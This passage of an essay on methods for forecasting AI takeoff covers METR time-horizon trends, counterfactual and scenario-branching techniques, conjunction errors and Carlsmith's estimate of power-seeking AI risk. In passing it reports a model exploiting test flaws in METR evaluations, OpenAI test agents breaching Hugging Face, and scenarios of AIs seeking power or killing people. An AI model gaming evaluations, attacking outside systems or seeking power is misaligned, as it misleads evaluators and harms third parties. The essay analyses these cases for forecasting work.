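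Davidson meant these figures as a starting point to be updated with evidence about actual AI systems, and five years of such evidence have since arrived. His method still shows that 64 years of failure to build AGI justify a low annual probability of success, but not one as low as 1 in 10,000 unless the forecaster already thought the project nearly hopeless in 1956. This weakens the common argument that AGI must be extremely unlikely soon because of that long record of failure.

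A forecaster who rejects every reference class because takeoff is unique avoids a bad comparison, but must then estimate the speed of takeoff from equations. Modellers who use such equations base their estimates of the returns to research on computer chess, computer vision and language models, which are themselves smaller reference classes. A reference class is easier to defend when its cases share the mechanism that would drive the new event, as computer chess does if AI research responds to extra effort the way chess programming did.

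### One series, three doubling times

A forecaster can avoid distant comparisons by extending a trend in AI itself, but has to decide where the trend begins. METR's time horizon measurements show how much that choice matters. The table METR (2026) published in January gives three doubling times for the 50 per cent horizon, depending on which models are included. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the table, at 320 minutes, and the last two columns extend each trend for two years from that point.

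| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 256 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 300 times | about 1,600 hours |

The horizon would be less than two 40-hour weeks on the slowest trend, more than six on the middle one and 40 on the fastest. All three trends are based on the same measurements of recent models.

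If progress sped up in 2024, including older models in the trend makes the forecast too slow. If a few good releases came close together by chance, fitting only the newer models exaggerates the pace. With so few models, it is hard to tell which happened. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11 per cent of the longer-run rate on one set of tasks. According to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, the first hint of a faster trend in 2024 was based on six data points. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point.

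The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because some older models scored lower and some recent ones higher. The new set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, double the previous number, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

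Errors in the horizons affect a forecast less than errors in the growth rate. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut delays every later milestone by about a third of a doubling time, or a month on the fastest trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which has not been tested. Their times would then be too short, and so would the horizons of the best AI systems.

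The long-run trend soon proved too slow. In January, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, slightly more than that trend implied. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

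By then, the best systems were reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating became a separate problem in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that METR (2026) found the model's result depended heavily on how evaluators treated those attempts.

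*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). Extending January's three trends to Astra's release in early September gives horizons of 14, 24 and 49 hours, so a 40-hour week is closest to the fastest trend. The comparison is rough because METR used new tasks, and Faisal notes that most of the human times for them are estimates. For the same reason, the increase in doubling time from 89 to 110 days is not good evidence of a slowdown.

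A comparison of growth rates also depends on whether the earlier period was normal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the assessment's main result, that Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that growth was 20 per cent below normal, the index would have risen about 1.5 times as fast as normal since October 2025.

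Even a well-measured trend may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. Succeeding about half the time on three-hour tasks is far from succeeding half the time on tasks that take a working week, about thirteen times as long. Much of that gap could come from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster.

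If the gap between time horizons on METR's tasks and on real work were constant, it would only delay a forecast. A 13-fold gap would add a little over a year if horizons double every 3.6 months. But Naam argues that the gap is growing. He estimates that at an 80 per cent success rate, agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap between real work and *AI 2027*'s forecast has roughly tripled since June. If that is right, horizons are doubling more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, and a modeller forecasting when AI will automate research would have to measure the real-work doubling time separately.

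## How should scenarios allow for turning points and chance events?

A growth trend leaves out events such as an assassination, a leaked memo or a fault that one engineer happens to notice. Historians and political scientists judge how much such events matter by imagining that one had gone differently and working out what would probably have followed, which they call a counterfactual.

Counterfactuals are easy to do badly, so Tetlock and Belkin proposed six tests for them in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A counterfactual argument should state clearly what changes and what follows. The change should be compatible with the reasoning that links it to the result, and it should alter as few known facts as possible. The argument should also fit accepted theories, fit known statistical patterns, and imply something that researchers can check against new evidence.

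An argument by the economic historian Robert Fogel arguably fails the test of compatibility. He claimed that the American economy would have grown almost as fast in the nineteenth century without railways, partly because someone would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that people who could build cars could surely have built railways. An AI scenario has the same fault if governments halt all large training runs while investors keep doubling their spending on chips.

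In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, Lebow (2000) keeps several of these tests but doubts that political science has theories solid enough to rely on. He adds tests for what else a change would affect. For example, Richard Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy, so it sounds reasonable that he would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 if he had won the 1960 election. But he would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

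When a scenario changes one condition, other people also respond to the change. Niall Ferguson argued that a larger German army might have averted the First World War. Lebow replies that if France and Russia had each enlarged their armies by half as much, Germany would have gained no advantage.

### Would war have come without Sarajevo?

Lebow's main example of a small change is Gavrilo Princip's assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. One of Princip's accomplices had already tried to kill the Archduke that day and failed. The Archduke's car later stopped near Princip only because the cars ahead had taken a wrong turn and needed to back up. If the procession had kept to its route, the Archduke would probably have gone home alive.

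War might still have come. Yoav Tenembaum, writing for the American Historical Association, recounts that Princip reportedly said in prison that Germany would have found another excuse. Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, disagrees. He describes three largely separate chains of events that, within a short time, changed how leaders in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg saw their situation. If the Austrian and German changes had come even two years apart, he argues, Austria would have been less intent on destroying Serbia, or Germany might not have encouraged it. He concludes that if war had not broken out in 1914, Europe would have had at least an even chance of a peaceful decade.

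It also mattered who died. Richard J. Evans (2014), reviewing Lebow's book *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, recalls the Archduke's grandson telling him that Franz Ferdinand had firmly opposed the war party in Vienna. The grandson is not a neutral witness, but if he was right, the assassination both gave that party a pretext and removed an opponent, which few other incidents could have done. Paul Schroeder, in a volume edited by Goertz and Levy (2005), argues instead that the war was unavoidable, because peace depended on the other powers helping to preserve Austria-Hungary and they were unwilling to do so.

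Part of this dispute is about dates. If there was an even chance of ten peaceful years, the risk of war was about 6.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of war would be 75 per cent within 20 years and 94 per cent within 40. A great war could therefore have been almost certain sooner or later, even if war in 1914 depended on a wrong turn. But a war in 1934 would have involved different weapons and perhaps different alliances, so the delay could have mattered a great deal.

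An outcome is overdetermined if so many paths lead to it that removing any one cause leaves it about as likely. It is contingent on an event if it would have been much less likely without that event. The same episode can involve both kinds of outcome. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within days, Microsoft had offered to hire him and his colleagues, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge. Control of OpenAI depended on what a few people did that week, but larger models would probably have been built either way, because many of the same people could have carried on at Microsoft.

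Hindsight makes outcomes look more inevitable than they were. Lebow and a colleague interviewed officials who had helped end the Cold War. Almost all thought it had to end when and how it did, but they also said that their own steps could easily have failed.

The wording of a question also affects how much contingency experts see. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis became inevitable, and also when every more violent end became impossible. Logically, the answers should match, but the experts saw more contingency when they considered the violent alternatives. In another experiment, experts judged the crisis more contingent after reading about three points at which it could have gone differently, and even more contingent if they also read why each was plausible. Lebow recommends such lists to correct for hindsight. The lists could also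 overcorrect, and the experiment couldn't test for this because there was no right answer to compare the judgements with. Anyone who asks experts for the probability of a turning point should ask in both forms and have them reconcile their answers.

### Building the branches

A scenario builder can apply these tests to the future by staying as close as possible to the facts of the present. The scenario builder first lists the actors and the choices each one has. Ferguson would limit historians to alternatives that people considered and wrote down at the time. Lebow objects that this would exclude accidents, illness and impulsive decisions. Ferguson's rule would also have excluded July's breach of Hugging Face, unless someone at OpenAI had written down beforehand that its test agents might attack another company.

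The builder then marks the points where a small, realistic change would alter what someone does next, and estimates the chance of each branch given what has already happened on that path. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions like these, such as how a projected timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

In this invented example, a company's AI does nearly all its coding, and an employee knows about a serious safety failure. The failure has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public. If it does, the government has a 50 per cent chance of halting the company's AI research for six months, compared with 10 per cent if the failure stays private. A halt slightly lowers the chance that AI will be doing most of the company's research within three years.

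| Failure becomes public | Government orders a halt | Chance of this path | Chance that AI then does most research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 70% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 80% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 70% |
| No | No | 63% | 80% |

Publicity makes a halt five times as likely, so the halt depends heavily on the employee. But the chance that AI takes over most research is 75 per cent if the failure becomes public and 79 per cent if it doesn't. The two branches differ so little on that outcome that a builder who cares only about automation can merge them. Merging saves a lot of work, because ten two-way splits produce 1,024 paths if no branches merge.

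Branches that rejoin on one outcome can still differ on another. Both endings of *AI 2027* include superintelligence and a deal between the United States and China, but almost everyone dies in only one of them. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker suggest that if the Spanish Armada had succeeded in 1588, England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon. Lebow points out that even a brief occupation could have had lasting effects that they didn't consider. A builder therefore has to check each outcome separately, as well as the assumption that brings the branches together. In the invented example, the branches would stay apart if publicity also drove away the investors who pay for the company's chips.

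Long paths are harder to defend. Fearon would accept only counterfactuals in which cause and effect are close in time and place. Lebow thinks this would rule out many of the most useful ones. Fearon's rule is still a reasonable guide to where a scenario builder should stop attaching numbers, even if the story continues.

### A 3 per cent chance every month

A good set of branches can still produce a misleading story if the writer takes the likelier branch every time. Lifland described the problem to AXRP. Suppose a startling event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always chooses the most likely month will never include it. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in 30 months is

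$$1-0.97^{30}\approx 0.60$$

An event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month has about a 60 per cent chance of happening at least once in 30 months. Writers may still be tempted to leave it out, because the story in which it never happens is the most likely single story, with a 40 per cent chance. A story in which it happens once, in a particular month, has a chance of only 1.2 per cent, but there are 30 of those stories, and many more in which it happens more than once. Leaving events out is even less realistic when a scenario covers several kinds. With five independent kinds, each with a 3 per cent monthly chance, the chance that none of them happens in 30 months is about 1 per cent.

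Lifland said the *AI 2027* team tried to avoid making its story too normal but probably didn't go far enough, and perhaps should have sampled more startling events. But he also noted that critics can attack any event that seems far-fetched, and that the particular event will indeed be unlikely.

Random draws make this criticism easier to answer. The writer lists possible shocks and their monthly probabilities, uses a computer to draw at random which ones happen and when, and writes up several of the results. In Lifland's example, about three stories in five should contain the event. Discarding odd results and drawing again until the story seems sensible would bring back the original bias.

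The 60 per cent figure assumes that the monthly chance is known. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent, the average is still 3, but the chance of at least one event in 30 months drops to 52 per cent. Shocks may also come in clusters, since one security breach can prompt investigations that uncover others. The simulation then has to raise the chance of a second event after the first, or it will spread the shocks too evenly and overstate the time decision-makers have to recover between them.

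### Choosing which scenarios to write

Builders can't read a thousand paths, so they need a way to choose a few. In one popular method, they use two uncertain factors as the axes of a grid and write a story for each of the four boxes. The method grew out of planning at the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack's team had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis. Shell's planners often used only two or three scenarios, and consultants such as Peter Schwartz, who had run Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, did more to popularise the grid.

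For AI, the axes might be fast or slow progress, and control by a few companies or by many. The grid is easy to remember, but it leaves out every other factor. It can also suggest that all four worlds are equally likely. Suppose fast and slow progress each have a 50 per cent chance, as do control by few and by many companies, but fast progress usually goes with few companies. Fast progress with few companies could then have a 40 per cent chance, and fast progress with many companies only 10 per cent.

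A grid describes where the world ends up but may leave out how it got there. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) describe how one such world comes about. Their earlier scenarios covered a broken military bureaucracy and a failure to agree on how AI changes war. In this one, both problems leave the American armed forces of 2040 with few results from years of AI projects. The scenario is a premortem, so they assume a failure and work out how it came about, using historical cases.

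One scenario has no decisive turning point. In it, a young marine gets past an automated sentry by holding a tortoise shell in front of his face, because the machine takes him for an endangered animal. Officers who remember such episodes rise through the ranks and resist civilian reformers. Replacing any one of them would change little, because the others would be enough to cause the failure. Scenario builders who look only for dramatic choices would miss futures like this.

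Builders who want to include more than two factors can list several settings for each, form every combination and discard the contradictory ones. Planners call this morphological analysis. Five factors with three settings each give 243 combinations, so builders still have to choose a few. Murray and colleagues chose their cybercrime scenarios in much the same way.

The British government's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, from around the time of its 2023 AI Safety Summit, are closer to this method than to a four-box grid. The Government Office for Science considered five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It wrote five scenarios, including one where AI disappoints and another where highly capable AI behaves unpredictably. Readers can see how the factors interact, but they can't tell from five scenarios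 which factor makes any two differ, because several change at once.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, took a narrower approach in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (February 2026). In its four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the last, AI matches or exceeds people at most kinds of cognitive work by 2030. The OECD presented all four as plausible and did not predict which would happen. Governments can use them to check whether a policy depends on a particular speed of progress. But the scenarios are organised around capability and include little about elections, wars or accidents, so two very different political histories could fit the same scenario.

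An event tree deals better with the order of events. Engineers used such trees in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, starting with a fault such as a broken pipe and considering whether each safety system would then work. In a tree for AI misuse, a criminal might first get access to a model, then find a target and then get past its defences. The builder must estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. The method works poorly if nobody can say what the first event would be, or if people respond by inventing options that aren't on the tree.

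A government might combine these methods by using the OECD's four speeds to set the background, building a tree of political choices under each one, and drawing the accidents at random. To choose which results to write up, Sarma and colleagues recommend scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially where preparation is poor. Under this rule, the government could keep a scenario with a 5 per cent chance and drop one with a 30 per cent chance. The resulting set is useful for finding gaps in a plan, but readers shouldn't mistake it for a sample of likely futures.

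### Letting other people choose

The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. A game gets around this because other people make the choices, and they may do something its designer never considered.

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, deciding over several rounds what to research and which policies to pursue, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, reports lessons from 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain, cybersecurity repeatedly proved important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These findings rest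 on the facilitators' experience, so they are better evidence of what can happen in the game than of how often it would happen in the world.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use a format RAND developed for nuclear crises in the early 1990s. In the original version, participants respond to a future crisis, then to a worse stage of it, and then return to the present to decide what would have left them better prepared. In the AGI series, participants play senior American officials. In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, AI-enabled attacks hit the United States, and the players have to respond before they know who or what is responsible. Their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, a criminal group or the AI itself. The July breach of Hugging Face later raised the same attribution problem on a smaller scale.

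Sceptics object that a game's result comes from its players and designers. If the rules reward the first team to build superintelligence, the teams will probably race, and this reveals little about real governments. Players also know that nobody will die if they gamble. Umpires can remove the surprises that a game is meant to produce. The Japanese navy held a war game before the 1942 Battle of Midway, in which it lost four aircraft carriers. Dice rolls in the game sank two of its carriers. A senior officer then reduced the number of hits and saved one of them, according to the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida, whose account historians treat with some caution.

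Running more games makes rare choices more likely to appear, but it does not correct biased rules. If an unusual choice has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each game, the chance of never seeing it is 77 per cent over five games and 11 per cent over 43. To find out whether a result comes from the players or the rules, organisers can keep the rules and change the players, for example by replacing AI researchers with diplomats, and then keep the same kind of players and change the rules. If teams stop racing when the rules reward the winner less heavily, the original rules caused much of the racing.

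Scenario writers also need to track what they have already taken from games. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. If later players of a game based on its story make similar choices, their agreement is weak evidence for the plot, because the story and the game share many assumptions. An unexpected move is still useful, because the writers can add it to the tree as a new branch and ask people who weren't at the game how likely it is.

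## Does a detailed story help or mislead its readers?

Every event that a writer adds to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. This follows from the conjunction rule,

$$P(A \text{ and } B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\le P(A)$$

where *P*(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* given that *A* has happened. Suppose a story has eight steps, each with an 80 per cent chance given the ones before. As with the eight-stage cyberattack described earlier, the chance of the whole story is only about 17 per cent. A reader who checks it one step at a time will find every step plausible, but the story will turn out false about five times in six.

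The outcome at the end of the story may be much more likely than the story itself, because events could also reach it by other paths. People who confuse the two probabilities can overestimate the chance of the story or underestimate the chance of its outcome.

### When the longer story seems likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of very high answers) was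 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47 per cent, when the invasion was added as a possible cause.

No individual forecaster broke the conjunction rule, because each saw only one version of the question. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. That is a reasonable defence of the forecasters, but it doesn't help the readers of a scenario, who, like the second group, see only one version, with the causes already filled in.

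In a related study, Tversky and Kahneman asked the same students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65 per cent wrongly gave a higher figure for the second. When the researchers first asked another group what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31 per cent. It was 25 per cent when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description.

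The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors come from asking about probabilities instead of frequencies. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that people's judgements of frequency also have large and systematic biases. Counting cases is still useful when reading a scenario. Of 100 worlds that start like the eight-step story, 80 still match it after one step, 51 after three and 17 at the end.

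### More branches, more probability

Scenario consultants often recommend imagining several futures as a cure for overconfidence. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on some of the experts whose forecasts he followed for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise in which experts first gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up. These added up to 1, as they should. When the experts then gave probabilities for more detailed branches, which combined election results, a referendum in Quebec, economic downturns and degrees of hostility, the total averaged 1.58.

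The effect was largest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, were less affected. In Tetlock's other tests, foxes had been the better forecasters. According to Econlib (2006), the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst, while hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. An exercise on the Japanese economy also led experts to raise their probabilities for things that didn't happen.

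Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't correct the error. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 75 per cent chance of staying together and a 25 per cent chance of breaking up. She then divides the break-up into five paths and gives each one 15 per cent because it sounds possible. The paths now total 75 per cent. If she scales everything down to total 100 per cent, staying together and breaking up each get 50 per cent, though she has learned nothing new about Canada. In Tetlock's exercise, this kind of adjustment left the foxes no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

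The experiments covered only two topics, and an exercise that makes change seem likelier will look inaccurate whenever little changes. Quebec's 1995 referendum on leaving Canada failed by about one percentage point, and if it had passed, some of the inflated estimates might have looked reasonable. But probabilities that add up to 2.09 are wrong whatever happens. The experiments are therefore better evidence that branching makes people's estimates inconsistent than that it makes people too alarmed. Anyone who asks experts to put numbers on a branching tree should ask for the overall probability first, then check the branch estimates against it.

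### Multiplying a risk away

Breaking an outcome into required steps can make it seem too unlikely. In AI, the dispute over this mostly concerns an estimate that Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, first published in April 2021. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimates the chance of each one, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

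| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best people at tasks such as science or hacking | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
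| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the future's potential value | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, but small changes to the individual steps could produce it. Raising the first five figures to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent, an increase of at most 12 points each, doubles the result. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the steps gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent.

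Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was Nate Silver's estimate that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver counted six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each (van Gelder, 2016, *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*). Yudkowsky objected that a candidate who has survived five stages has shown he is stronger than expected, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 per cent.

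The size of this error can be large. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Before the contest, his chance at any one stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 per cent. But his real chance of getting through all six is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.9^6+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.1^6\approx 0.27$$

because a strong candidate will probably pass them all. After five successes he is almost certainly strong, and his chance at the sixth is about 90 per cent.

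Carlsmith estimated each step given the earlier ones, so he didn't make the simple version of this mistake. He accepts that he may not have adjusted far enough, since it is hard to imagine how much one would have learned by the time the earlier steps had happened. In his case, it also isn't obvious which way to adjust. A trillion dollars of damage caused by AI systems would suggest that people could not control them, which is a reason to expect worse, but it would also frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith gives both reasons for his estimate of 40 per cent at the fifth step.

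A chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same end. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which all six conditions must hold, with that of the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several conditions would be enough for catastrophe. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praises the report's reasoning but considers its estimate of 5 per cent much too low. Carlsmith agrees that catastrophe could happen without all six steps, and would add a percentage point or two for this. Soares's disagreement is much larger. He and Carlsmith differ over whether catastrophe or safety requires many things to go a particular way, and better arithmetic won't resolve that.

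People also avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90 per cent for any step will give a ten-step chain at most a 35 per cent chance, even if every step is nearly certain. To guard against this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This only weakly confirms his first estimate, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and had become used to thinking in six steps.

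Yudkowsky also accused Jeff Kaufman of this fallacy, because Kaufman had estimated in stages the chance that a person frozen after death could one day be scanned and revived as a computer simulation. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that he had estimated each stage given the earlier ones and could see only one serious route to success. He concedes that his first attempt had too many "other" categories, which together gave an inflated 75 per cent chance of failure. But he thinks that working through the steps usually helps, because people who skip them tend to forget how much has to go right. Businesses do this when they estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and in his experience it works better than guessing the final figure. However, those businesses can check each step against thousands of past visitors, and there is no comparable record for the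 steps to an AI catastrophe.

Giving middling probabilities therefore biases the total downwards when the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of required steps, and upwards when the forecaster combines those of alternative routes. A sceptic can make almost any risk look small by listing ten required steps. Someone worried about AI who lists ten independent routes to disaster, at only 5 per cent each, gets a total of 40 per cent. A reader can test either argument by merging neighbouring items on the list and asking the author to estimate again. If the total changes a lot, it depended partly on the length of the list.

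In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky worries that futurists could invent "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories" and that readers would accept them uncritically.

### What the detail is for

A detailed story can be valuable even if it is very unlikely. One workable story is enough to refute the claim that an AI system has no way to gain power over people. Despite their warnings, Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. A story's ending is at least as probable as the story itself, because the ending happens whenever the story does.

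Details also give critics something specific to dispute. Carlsmith says he used numbers because they make disagreement more productive than phrases like "significant risk" do. A critic who thinks his third step deserves 80 per cent instead of 40 can calculate that the overall probability doubles to about 10 per cent.

Critics may attack a detail that the argument doesn't depend on. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the authors thought that by then the deaths would have happened one way or another, because AIs with the wrong goals were already running everything, and that they had picked one mechanism. A biologist who showed that the weapon wouldn't work would refute that part of the story but not the argument. Scenario writers could prevent much of this confusion by marking which details they consider essential. Lifland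 described a trade-off in how specific to be, since vague statements are more likely to be true but specific ones are more useful to work through.

Specific details matter most for preparation. A warning that AI could disrupt the electricity supply gives an official little to do. If the story is that attackers wreck three large transformers in January and replacements take a year to arrive, the official can find out how many spares exist. The spares would also help after a storm. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones, and they warn planners against settling for futures that seem comfortable and probable.

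Carlsmith has more general doubts about his own scenario. It feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions usually turn out wrong, often in ways their authors never considered. He also notes that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Neither doubt is about a particular step in the scenario, so he tried to allow for both roughly when choosing his numbers.

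### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Controlled studies of scenario planning have had mixed results. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students who worked through scenarios generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is a sign of less overconfidence. But in three field experiments that Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published in 2015, using several scenarios to judge long-term investments made experts neither more nor less confident on average. Their opinion of an investment rose after a scenario in which it did well and fell after one in which it did badly. There was also some evidence that they came to prefer more flexible investments.

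That preference is probably the most encouraging result for AI planning, where flexibility is valuable because nobody knows how fast AI will progress. But the preference depends on people seeing several scenarios. If experts' opinions follow whichever story they last read, an agency that reads only one vivid account of takeoff may plan for that account.

The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that Tetlock helped to lead, also tested training. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that forecasters learned either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, in less than an hour a year. The scenario training covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases. It also included a reminder that probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, the rule that the experts had broken in the Canada exercise. In 2014, Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that training in probability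 made forecasters more accurate. The forecasts were about world politics and came true or failed within months, so the results provide little evidence about whether scenarios help organisations make better long-term decisions.

### Forecasts that change the future

Published forecasts can also affect the events they describe. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. "Moore's Law" began as a description of a trend, but the industry came to use it as a schedule. From the 1990s, chip companies and their suppliers drew up shared roadmaps of the equipment they would need to meet it. A company that expected its rivals to meet the schedule had to meet it too. Planning around a forecast doesn't remove physical limits, though. The industry had planned on much higher processor clock speeds,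 but they stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s because the chips got too hot.

AI forecasts may now have a similar effect. Sarma and colleagues say that takeoff analyses and models based on computing power increasingly shape investment in AI. They also treat investment as useful evidence about when AGI will arrive, because investors are making informed bets with their own money. Both can be true, but a forecaster who relies on that evidence risks counting it twice. If investors buy chips because they believe a forecast of rapid progress, and those purchases then make the forecaster more confident, part of that confidence comes from the forecast itself, although the chips will still speed up research.

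A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose a disaster has a 20 per cent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to remove 0.6 points of risk. If *f* is the published forecast, the actual risk is

$$p(f)=0.20-0.6f$$

A forecaster who publishes a risk of 20 per cent will bring the risk down to 8 per cent, so the forecast will prove too pessimistic. The only accurate forecast is 12.5 per cent, because only that figure equals the risk that results from publishing it. But publishing 12.5 per cent leaves people in more danger than publishing 20 per cent would. A forecaster can avoid choosing between honesty and safety by publishing both the risk if nobody reacts and the risk after the expected reaction.

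Warnings that work are also hard to tell from false alarms. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored only the last two digits of a date's year, and few serious failures followed. People still disagree about how much of that work was necessary. A takeoff scenario that prompts governments to slow AI down would leave the same doubt, unless its writer had recorded beforehand what they expected to happen without a slowdown.

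## How can a model be tested before the event it describes?

Nobody can compare a takeoff model with a real takeoff yet, but critics can find many of its faults now. The easiest tests need only the model's text and code, and one person can do them in a few days. The most demanding need a second team of modellers or several years of waiting. It makes sense to start with the easy ones, because they can show whether the model makes a given prediction before anyone waits two years to score it.

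### Reading the code and tracing the inputs

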